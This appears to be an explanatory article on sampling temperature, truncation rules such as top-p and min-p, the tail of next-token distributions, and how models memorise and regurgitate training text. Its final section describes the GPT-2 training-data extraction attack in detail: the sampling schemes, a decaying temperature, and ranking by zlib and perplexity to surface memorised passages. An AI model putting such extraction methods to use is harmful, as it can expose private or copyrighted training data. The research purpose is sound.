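# Sampling temperature and the tail of the next-token distribution: how rare training content surfaces in generated text

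## What is the tail of a next-token distribution, and what counts as memorised text?

A large language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Software picks one of the options at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Most of the output is new, but some of it reproduces the training data word for word, such as an email address, a licence notice, or a few paragraphs of a newspaper article. Whether such a passage appears depends on what training stored in the model and on how often the software picks low-probability options. Temperature is the best-known setting that controls how often it picks them.

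### From scores to text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. A model's vocabulary is the set of all its tokens. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama models grew from 32,000 tokens in the second generation to 128,000 in the third, and *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) cites this growth as typical of successive models.

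At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 5, 3 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%, which make up the next-token distribution. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

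A separate procedure then picks the next token from the model's distribution, as *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains for an audience of lawyers. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will probably rate "time" highest, and if so, greedy decoding will always pick it. Other procedures involve chance, and some reshape the distribution first, for instance by dividing every logit by a temperature.

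Because each token depends on the ones before it, the probability of a whole text is a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, so it is very sensitive to them. A 50-token passage whose tokens each have probability 0.5 appears about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If each token has probability 0.99, the passage appears in about 60% of attempts.

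### Head and tail

At most steps, a small group of tokens, called the head, holds most of the probability. The remaining tokens are the tail. Nobody has fixed an exact boundary between the two. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) puts the head at between one and a thousand tokens. It describes the tail as tens of thousands of candidates that each have a low probability but together receive too much.

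The tail causes trouble because its small probabilities add up. Suppose a tail has 100,000 tokens, each with a probability of one in two million. Each token's probability is negligible, but together they hold 5% of the probability, so software that draws 200 tokens from distributions like this will pick a tail token about ten times. Each odd token then becomes part of the context for the next step. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from the unaltered distributions of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, the text drifted into nonsense, which they attributed to the tail.

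The shape of the distribution varies greatly with context. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives two examples from GPT-2. When a document starts with "Donald", the large version of the model gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. When a document starts with "The", a standard rule for cutting off the tail still leaves more than ten thousand words. So whether a word with a probability of one in ten thousand is odd or ordinary depends on the context.

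Tokens in the tail keep some probability partly because softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive, so it cannot return exactly zero for a finite logit. That alone would still allow probabilities too small ever to matter. The larger reason is the training objective. For each token in the training text, the model incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. The loss is 0.69 (in natural logarithms) at p = 0.5 and 13.8 at one in a million, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training therefore discourages the model from ruling out any word that might appear. Hewitt and colleagues add that developers often train on each text only once, so at every step the model has to leave some probability for words that might appear in new text.

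They describe the outcome as a mixture in which most of the model's distribution approximates the true one and a small remainder is spread almost evenly over the entire vocabulary. This idealisation is useful because it separates two kinds of continuation in the tail, those that are real but uncommon and filler that no writer would produce. The probabilities alone do not distinguish them. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that an ungrammatical sentence has a small but nonzero probability, and that a high probability means a sentence is typical, not that it is correct.

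In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) give a reason to expect that bigger models will clear away little of the filler. Word frequencies follow a power law, with the item of rank i appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. In a simple model of learning from m samples of such data, the chance of producing an item that occurred exactly once in training shrinks as m^(1/α − 1). For program code they measured α at about 1.5, so a thousand times more data cuts that chance tenfold. For ordinary text α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and the chance barely falls. They then measured how far the randomness of generated text exceeds what human text would warrant, in models from about half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). That excess shrank with model size about as slowly as the theory predicts.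 At an exponent of −0.10, cutting it tenfold would take ten billion times more data. The study used only three datasets, and the theory treats tokens as independent draws, which they aren't. Still, it is hard to dispute that any collection of text, however large, will contain things that appear only once.

### Memorised, regurgitated, extracted

Those one-off items connect the tail to memorisation, a word people have used for several different things. The definitions of Cooper and Grimmelmann, a computer scientist and a law professor, have caught on outside the field; Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) opens with them. A model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from it, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation is when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction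 is regurgitation that a user causes on purpose.

On this account, memorisation happens during training and is a fact about the model's weights, while regurgitation happens later, if at all, when the model outputs the text. A model can hold a passage that no prompt has yet elicited, and an output filter can block a passage without removing it from the model. Nobody can read text directly off the weights, so researchers mostly measure memorisation by trying to extract text, which gives a lower bound on how much the model has memorised.

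When a model outputs a training text, the text may have come from the prompt rather than the model. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that, with precise enough measurement and translation, one can find a *New York Times* article in a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the prompt would have to contain the whole article, so the toothpick contributes nothing. By contrast, when the *Times* prompted GPT-4 with the opening of an article, the model continued it for hundreds of words that were not in the prompt.

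Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, are less willing to infer memorisation from output. In their example, a model that prints all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have seen them in training or may have done the multiplication. The disagreement concerns only text that a capable model could work out or guess, and a model could not plausibly produce a long, idiosyncratic passage that way. An email address is an intermediate case because it is short, but much of it is arbitrary and cannot be derived from general knowledge.

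### Why a model memorises rare text

Repetition partly explains memorisation, because training on each extra copy of a passage further raises the probability of the same tokens in the same order. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text with all duplicates removed, then gave each model the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and let it continue greedily. Models trained on very small sets reproduced every passage. As the sets grew, the rate fell until the models reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never trained on.

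Text that occurs only once in the training data may still be memorised. Feldman (2019) gives the classic argument for this in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* Data falls into many small types, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle, and the frequencies of these types have a long tail, so some types occur only once in a training set of n examples. If such a type makes up about one in n of all cases, more examples of it will turn up later, and a learner that has memorised the first one will do better on them. If the type is an oddity that won't recur, memorising it is useless. The learner cannot tell from one example which is the case, so it has to memorise both kinds to come close to the lowest possible error.

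Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types, where the frequency of the i-th most common type is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

The theorem concerns labels in classification, and an example counts as memorised if the learner gets its label right only when that example was in the training set. Next-token prediction is also a kind of classification, with the vocabulary as the set of labels, so the argument carries over by analogy. It gives a much stronger reason to store the fact that a particular address follows a particular name than to store a page of prose. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that it is unclear how far such results extend to ordinary datasets.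 *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first work to check the theory on language tasks.

Feldman's argument is compatible with the experiment of Morris and colleagues, because Feldman shows what an ideal learner would gain from storing one-off items, while Morris and colleagues measured the limited capacity of real models. They trained small GPT-style models, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from storage. The total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they added. The figure depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits from synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits in a version of the experiment with random labels.

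Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. Even at the highest of these rates, 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store only 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of the text, assuming that the rate holds at that size. It therefore cannot have memorised most of what it trained on. But 3.6 gigabytes is enough for about 40 million of the 64-token random strings from the experiment, so a model that memorises only a small fraction of its training text could still memorise a great many passages.

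### Rare in what sense?

"Rare" can mean rare in the training data, at a single step of generation, or across everything a model writes for all its users. Something can be rare in one sense but not in another, and this happens more often than one would expect.

*Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) counted tokens in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, using the vocabulary of Llama 3.1. About 16,100 of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary accounted for 95% of the text, and the remaining 87% of the vocabulary accounted for the last 5%. A token that is rare in training data can still be almost certain in a particular context, such as the last fragment of an unusual surname, while "the", one of the most common words in English, is very unlikely straight after "Donald".

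Now suppose that an invented address, lena.q.vastrik@example.org, appeared a few times in the training data, always after the words "For corrections write to", and that the model has memorised it. Many other addresses follow the same words, so the first token of this one might have a probability of one in 50,000. That puts it deep in the tail. Once that token is in place, however, the context matches little else in the training data, and each of the next twelve tokens might have a probability of 0.99. The chance of the complete address after those words is then about one in 56,000, and almost all of the improbability lies in the first step. (The numbers are illustrative.)

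If the model had not memorised the address, each later token would also be unlikely. If each had a one in a hundred chance of being correct, the chance of the whole string would be about 2 in 10²⁹, and no realistic amount of sampling would produce it. A draw from the tail can therefore lead to the full address only if the model has memorised the rest.

How often the address appears in practice also depends on what people type. If one conversation in a million contains the lead-in, the address will appear about once in 56 billion conversations. Someone who supplies both the lead-in and the first token will get the rest of the address nearly nine times in ten. A decoding rule that cuts off the tail can block the first token of the address but has almost no effect on the other twelve.

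## How do temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p change which unlikely tokens appear?

Before software picks a token, it usually adjusts the model's next-token distribution. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely without ruling any of them out. Truncation rules some of them out and rescales the probabilities of all the tokens that remain. Many systems use both, and the order affects the result.

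### How temperature changes the odds

To apply a temperature T, the software divides every logit by T before the softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Raising exp(zᵢ) to the power 1/T gives exp(zᵢ/T). So the software could get the same result by raising each original probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The total is the same for every token, so it cancels out of the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities. If one token is r times as likely as another at T = 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. Odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1 at T = 2, and 10,000 to 1 at T = 0.5.

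The three-token vocabulary in the previous section had probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. At T = 2 these become about 69%, 25% and 6%. At T = 0.5 they become 98.2%, 1.8% and less than 0.01%. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens. As T approaches zero, the top token's share approaches 100% and sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, derive the formula from a trade-off. Suppose a decoder can use any distribution q over the tokens, and its designer wants a high average logit but also some variety. The decoder could then maximise

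Σᵢ qᵢzᵢ − T Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ

The second part, including its minus sign, is T times the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another gains nothing, so zᵢ − T ln qᵢ must be equal for all tokens. Solving for qᵢ gives the temperature formula. At T = 0, only the average logit counts, and all the probability goes to the top token. At any higher temperature, giving an excluded token a tiny probability raises the entropy so steeply that the total always increases, so temperature alone cannot remove a token from the tail at any setting above zero.

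### Why the tail can take over suddenly

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, so that each has a probability of one in a million. The main token is 900,000 times as likely as any one of the others. At temperature T that ratio becomes 900,000^(1/T), which gives:

| Temperature | Main token | Whole tail | Each tail token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 1 in 320 million |
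| 1.0 | 90% | 10% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.2 | 48% | 52% | 1 in 190,000 |
| 1.3 | 28% | 72% | 1 in 140,000 |
| 1.5 | 9% | 91% | 1 in 110,000 |

At T = 1.5, the main token is still by far the most likely single token, but the 100,000 tail tokens together are more likely. Their combined probability overtakes the main token's at a temperature of about 1.19, which is not an extreme setting. Real tails are less even, and at many steps they hold much less than 10% of the probability, so this temperature varies from step to step.

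For rare content, the last column matters more than the tail's total. Going from T = 1 to T = 1.5 makes a tail pick nine times as likely, but a particular token in that tail would still appear only about once in 110,000 draws. No temperature could make it more than ten times as likely as it was at T = 1, because an even distribution over 100,001 tokens gives each of them a probability of about one in 100,000. Lowering the temperature has a much bigger effect, making the token 320 times rarer at T = 0.7 than at T = 1.

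A higher temperature also changes the mix of tail tokens that get sampled. Suppose that at T = 1 an unusual but sensible word has a probability of one in 10,000 and a senseless one has a probability of one in a million. The sensible word is then 100 times as likely as the senseless one, compared with about 720 times at T = 0.7 and about 22 times at T = 1.5. Raising the temperature therefore produces more rare words of both kinds, but the senseless ones increase faster.

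### How small chances add up over a long text

If each step has a probability q of picking a token from the tail, the chance of at least one tail token in n tokens is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With the 0.03% tail from the example at T = 0.7, about 27% of 1,000-token texts would contain a tail token, and a 32,000-token chain of reasoning would contain about ten on average. With the 10% tail at T = 1, 99.5% of 50-token texts would contain at least one. To keep the chance of any tail token below 1% over 32,000 tokens, q would have to be about three in ten million.

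How much harm a tail pick does depends on what follows. Hewitt and colleagues show the worst case with a 5-gram model, a much simpler kind of model that predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text. They mixed its predictions with a small amount of a uniform distribution over all words. The output reads well until the model draws a word that the counts did not allow. The recent words then form a sequence that never occurred in training, so the model has no counts to use and falls back on the uniform distribution, which makes the next sequence unfamiliar too. Modern models recover better from an odd word, but they can also spiral like this.

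A sampled token can make an answer wrong even when it looks plausible. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) took 100 correct solutions to arithmetic problems that Llama 3.1 8B (a Meta model with 8 billion parameters) had produced by greedy decoding. Where the model's top choice was a whole number, they tried sampled tokens instead and finished each solution greedily. At some positions, the change usually made the answer wrong. In one problem about the cost of sports gear, "20" led to the correct total of 115, while "30" led to 105. No rule for removing nonsensical tokens would reliably catch this error, because 30 is a plausible price.

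Long outputs give such errors more chances to happen. In *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*, Dia (2026) cut the tail while a reasoning model generated its practice answers during reinforcement learning. Compared with no truncation, scores on percentage-scored benchmarks rose by an average of 1.9 points with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 3.8 points with 16,000 and 5.2 points with 32,000, as expected if tail picks accumulate. However, Dia's method changed the training as well as the sampling, so the results don't isolate the effect of the tail on a finished model. The method also lowered the model's competitive programming rating at the shortest limit.

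### Four ways to cut off the tail

Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, set out the common truncation rules side by side:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the total reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability.
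- Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed threshold, ε.

The software then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so every remaining token becomes more likely than before. If a rule leaves no tokens, as epsilon sampling can when the distribution is very flat, Li and colleagues keep the most probable one.

Suppose the word after "She poured herself a cup of" has these probabilities: tea 50%, coffee 25%, water 10%, milk 6%, wine 4%, cocoa 3%, broth 1.5% and gravel 0.5%. Top-k with k = 3 keeps tea, coffee and water. Top-p with p = 0.9 also keeps milk, which brings the total to 91%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 sets its threshold at 2.5%, so it also keeps wine and cocoa. Epsilon sampling with ε = 0.01 removes only gravel.

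None of these rules suits every context. A fixed k keeps too many tokens when only one word makes sense and too few when hundreds do. Top-p can remove words that are quite likely. Hewitt and colleagues point out that after "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" alone a probability above 0.95, so top-p with p = 0.95 removes every other continuation. A single epsilon threshold would have to be impractically small to allow all the words that can follow "The".

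Min-p sets its threshold using only the top token's probability. In *Top-H Decoding*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025) object that this ignores the shape of the rest of the distribution. If two distributions have the same top probability, min-p sets the same threshold for both, even if one has a few strong alternatives and the other has hundreds of weak ones. Their rule, top-H, adds tokens in descending order of probability and stops before the entropy of the kept set exceeds a fixed share of the original entropy, normally 40%.

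### Why the order matters

Top-k gives the same set whether the software applies temperature before or after it, because temperature never changes the ranking. Top-p, min-p and epsilon sampling all use the probabilities themselves, which temperature does change. The table shows how many of the eight words in the example survive:

| Rule | T = 0.5, then truncation | Truncation first, at any T | T = 2, then truncation |
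|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.01 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

When temperature is applied before truncation, T = 2 lets "gravel" through both min-p and epsilon sampling, but when truncation is applied first, "gravel" cannot be sampled at any temperature. Temperature raises the ratio of a token's probability to the top token's probability to the power 1/T, so a min-p fraction of f applied after temperature is equivalent to f^T applied before it. A fraction of 0.05 therefore acts like 0.0025 at T = 2 and 0.000125 at T = 3.

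The order can matter even more for top-p. In the earlier example with 100,000 tail tokens, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only the main token if it is applied before temperature. If a temperature of 1.5 is applied first, the main token holds only 9% of the probability, and top-p must keep about 89,000 tail tokens to reach 90%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 would exclude the whole tail in either order, which is a large part of its appeal at high temperatures.

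A newer rule, top-nσ, avoids the problem by keeping tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit. As Dia explains, dividing all the logits by T scales the gaps and the standard deviation equally, so the rule keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

### Is the tail noise or knowledge?

People first adopted truncation because it made text read better. In 2019 Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced top-p, had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents, generating 5,000 passages with each method. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a text's tokens are less probable on average. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to a typical token probability of one in 12. Human text scored 12.4. Sampling from the unaltered distributions scored 22.7, so the model was picking too many unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding scored 1.5, and 74% of its passages ended in a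 repeating loop. Top-p with p = 0.95 scored 13.1, close to human text.

Top-k came nearly as close, at 13.8, when k was raised to 640, so top-p isn't necessarily the only good way to cut the tail. The comparison shows that the tail as a whole received too much probability, but not that any particular token in it was wrong.

Hewitt and colleagues modeled the tail as real words mixed with evenly spread filler, and used this model to decide which tokens to keep. They described truncation as "desmoothing", meaning that it removes the filler. If filler makes up at most 20% of the probability and is spread over 50,000 words, it gives each word a probability of at most about four in a million. Any word clearly above that must have some real support. But one of the thresholds they suggest for epsilon sampling is 0.0003, about 75 times higher, so by this calculation it also removes many genuine words.

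Their preferred rule, eta sampling, lowers the probability threshold when the model's distribution is spread out. The threshold is the smaller of ε and √ε × exp(−h), where h is the entropy. If ε = 0.0009 and 1,000 words are equally likely, each word has a probability of 0.001 and the threshold is about 0.00003, so eta sampling keeps them all. Epsilon sampling with the same ε keeps them only narrowly, and with 2,000 equally likely words, none would meet its threshold.

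Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can ensure that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. No threshold can guarantee this and also keep every token with a nonzero true probability, because that probability can be arbitrarily small. They also use a known limitation of the models' output layer to show, without a threshold, that certain tokens have a nonzero true probability, which makes it possible to keep some low-probability tokens while discarding others that the model ranks higher.

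Such theories are hard to test because nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) instead used an artificial language, in which they could calculate the exact probability of every sentence. They trained a GPT-2-type model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as the language. Then they trained new models on a million sentences from the first model and tested them on 500,000 others.

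The new models gave the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. They gave too much probability to ill-formed sentences, which the researchers made by altering good ones, and not to common sentences. The tail therefore contained too much noise alongside the knowledge. More training data reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

In the same experiment, by about the fifth pass through the training data, the medium-sized model gave the sentences it had trained on almost exactly their true probabilities, however rare they were. Its estimates for unseen sentences stayed too low. Memorisation could therefore make the model more likely to generate a rare sentence from its training data than an equally rare one it had never seen.

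Truncation rules have no way of using this difference. The invented email address in the previous section began with a token whose probability was one in 50,000. Epsilon sampling at 0.0003 would remove it, and so would top-k with k = 40 if 40 other tokens were more likely. Top-p might keep it if the distribution was flat enough. In each case the outcome depends on the token's probability and on the competition, and the fact that a memorised address lies behind it makes no difference. (What temperature does to a whole memorised passage also depends on the later tokens, a question for a later section.)

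### The dispute over min-p

If the tail is mostly harmful at high temperatures, a better way of cutting it should raise test scores. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p and reported large gains. In one example, a definition of a rainbow stops just before the word "light". The model gives that word a probability of 98.3%, which falls to 34.4% at T = 3. Top-p raises it only to 38.2% because it keeps many alternatives, while min-p raises it to 80.9% and leaves "sunlight" as the only alternative.

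They then tested Mistral 7B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Temperature | GPQA, no truncation | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, no truncation | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 22.8 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
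| 1.5 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Min-p's 24.6% at T = 3 shows that the model could still name an option, which it could hardly do with the other methods, but it isn't evidence of scientific reasoning. GSM8K is more informative because the model has to produce a number. At T = 1.5, min-p scored far higher than top-p on GSM8K, but only about half as high as either method did at T = 0.7.

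Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate the quality and diversity of stories by Llama 3 70B, and concluded that min-p scored consistently higher than top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the ratings in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disagreed. They found that the original paper had left out a third of the scores, those for plain sampling without truncation. Nguyen and colleagues later added these scores to their table.

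The original analysis pooled all the settings into one test, including top-p with p = 0.1, which leaves so few options that the stories were nearly identical. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran twelve separate tests on the higher-diversity settings, comparing min-p with two other methods on two kinds of rating at three temperatures. Min-p scored significantly higher in five tests at the 5% level. After a correction for running twelve tests, only one of those differences remained significant, for quality against plain sampling at T = 3.

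Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second study that changed several things at once, including applying temperature before truncation instead of after it. As the cup-of-tea example shows, changing this order can produce a different method under the same name. In the second study, min-p outscored the other methods under some settings, but only at temperatures where it scored lower than it did at others.

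For GSM8K, Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger search. It covered nine models in base and instruction-tuned versions, 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, and six settings for each truncation rule. They compared the best score each method reached when all methods tried the same number of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. When they repeated the search with a different prompt format, min-p scored higher than the other methods for two of twelve models.

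The two sides were partly answering different questions. Min-p preserves more accuracy at T = 1.5, which matters to someone who insists on sampling at that temperature. Anyone free to lower the temperature will get a better score by doing so, and then has little reason to prefer min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures, but their criticism shows that the evidence does not support the claim that min-p is better in general.

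### When truncation helps

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at the more ordinary temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Each model answered 50 GSM8K problems and 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test, three times at every setting.

Under plain sampling, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 48% to 10%, while Qwen3 4B stayed at about 64%. Hermes 3 has the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B but was trained differently afterward, and it lost half as much. So the temperature at which unlikely tokens begin to dominate differs between models, and training after the base model stage can change it.

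The fragile models stopped giving answers rather than choosing wrong ones more often. The share of responses that ran to the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points. When another AI model classified a sample of the texts, it labelled all eight of Llama's cut-off responses at T = 1.3 as degenerate and all eight at T = 0.7 as coherent reasoning that had reached the length limit. The degenerate texts began sensibly but turned into random fragments partway through, much like the 5-gram model's text after its first impossible word.

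Truncation prevented most of this. At T = 1.3, every truncation rule improved every fragile model that La Rosa tested it on, and the best rule for each task brought accuracy to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. The order of temperature and truncation also affected Llama's scores on MMLU-Pro, which are averaged here over versions of the model at different numerical precision. Without truncation, Llama scored 7%. Top-p with p = 0.95 raised this to 16% when temperature was applied first and to 37.5% when truncation was applied first. Min-p scored 39.5% and 43.5% in the same two orders, and top-nσ scored 48.8%.

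Among the models La Rosa tested with the full set of truncation rules, six had held their accuracy, and truncation gave them no useful gain at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, although 50 questions per task are too few to rule out a gain of up to 9 points. In the seven models in the main experiment, reversing the order of temperature and truncation changed scores by at most 4 points at those temperatures. These results are consistent with both sides of the min-p dispute, because truncation recovers accuracy lost at high temperature and adds little when none has been lost.

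On these tasks, then, the tail tokens that appeared at high temperature were overwhelmingly noise. But each question had one correct answer, so rare, accurate training text would have earned no credit unless it answered the question. La Rosa tested the models with their extended reasoning mode off. In a small check with it on, Qwen3 8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that longer outputs are more exposed to this noise.

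### The settings people actually use, and faults that bypass them

Most users never choose a temperature. In July 2026, La Rosa found a default of 1.0 in the reference documentation for OpenAI's chat-completions interface and Anthropic's messages interface. Llama 3.1 8B came with a default of 0.6, and llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, used 0.8. Mistral suggested 0.15 in the instructions for its chat models.

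People who run an open-weight model themselves can set any temperature, but users of a company's service may not be able to, even if its interface has a temperature setting. According to its documentation, OpenAI fixed both temperature and top-p at 1 for o1, the reasoning model it previewed in 2024. According to its guide to extended thinking, a mode introduced in 2025, Anthropic did not allow users to change the temperature while a Claude model was using that mode.

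Faults in the software that picks tokens can also make strange tokens appear, even at ordinary settings. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes two such faults, which affected some of its Claude models. The first began on August 25, when engineers gave some servers a faulty configuration, which occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared in the context. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

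The second fault was in top-k, where the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens faster. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong tokens. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so it was hard to reproduce. An earlier workaround had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k calculation and accepted a small loss of speed. In both cases the model's own distribution could have been sensible, so a stray character in a reply is weak evidence about what the model learned in training.

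## Does training text appear when nobody asks for it?

A long passage that matches a web page word for word is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a stray character. The most reliable way to get such a passage is to prompt the model with its opening, which a later section covers. Without that prompt, the passage appears only if sampling happens to produce its first few tokens. Researchers have looked for copied text in large batches of unprompted samples and in ordinary conversations with chatbots.

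### 600,000 samples from GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) argued in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model's average loss can hide individual passages that the model predicts far better than it should. GPT-2's average loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text, and many people at the time took small gaps like this to mean that large language models memorised very little.

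"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users linked to, passing over the text about 12 times after removing duplicate documents. The model was public but the training data wasn't, so the researchers had to guess which outputs were copies and then ask OpenAI to check.

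In their first attempt, they gave the model only a marker for the start of a text, sampled 256 tokens using top-k with k = 40, and repeated this 200,000 times. Then they read the samples with the lowest perplexity. These included the full text of the MIT software licence and the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site. All the memorised text they found this way had probably appeared many times in the training data.

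Carlini and colleagues describe this first attack as having low precision and low recall. Precision was low because many of the top-ranked samples weren't copies, since GPT-2 also gives a high probability to repeated phrases such as "I love you". Recall was low because the attack found no rare text, and several hundred samples were copies of the same Vaughn Live guidelines. Top-k sampling contributed to the low recall because it can't start a text with a token outside the 40 most likely.

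To reach less common openings, the researchers tried a temperature that starts at 10 and falls to 1 over the first 20 tokens. At T = 10, a token that was a million times less likely than the top token becomes only about four times less likely, so a sample can begin with almost anything. But at that temperature, a model that had started a memorised passage would almost certainly leave it at the next token. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.99 at T = 1 and 50,000 other tokens share the rest equally. Without truncation, the correct token's probability would be about one in 11,000 at T = 10, and still only 4% at T = 2. Once the temperature is back at 1, the probability is 0.99 again and the model can follow the passage to its end.

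"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" also prompted GPT-2 with 5 to 10 tokens taken at random from a separate collection of web text, then generated the continuations with top-k sampling. Each of the paper's three sampling schemes produced 200,000 samples.

The researchers could not read all 600,000 samples, so they ranked each batch in six ways. Two rankings used GPT-2 XL's perplexity alone, one over the whole sample and the other over its most predictable stretch of 50 tokens. The other four ranked a sample higher when GPT-2 XL's perplexity was low relative to one of these measures: GPT-2 Small's perplexity, GPT-2 Medium's perplexity, the sample's size after compression with zlib, or GPT-2 XL's own perplexity on the same text in lower case. The zlib comparison moves a looping phrase down the list, because it compresses very well as well as having a low perplexity, and moves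 a memorised string of random characters up, because it hardly compresses at all.

For each of the 18 combinations of sampling scheme and ranking, the researchers picked 100 samples from the top 1,000, skipping near-duplicates. They searched the web for matches by hand, and OpenAI checked all 1,800 candidates against the training data. This confirmed 604 distinct memorised texts, or about a third of the candidates.

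| Sampling scheme | Memorised, of 100 ranked by perplexity | Memorised, of 100 ranked against zlib | Distinct memorised texts, all six rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k from an empty start | 9 | 59 | 191 |
| Decaying temperature | 3 | 46 | 140 |
| Openings from web pages | 39 | 67 | 273 |

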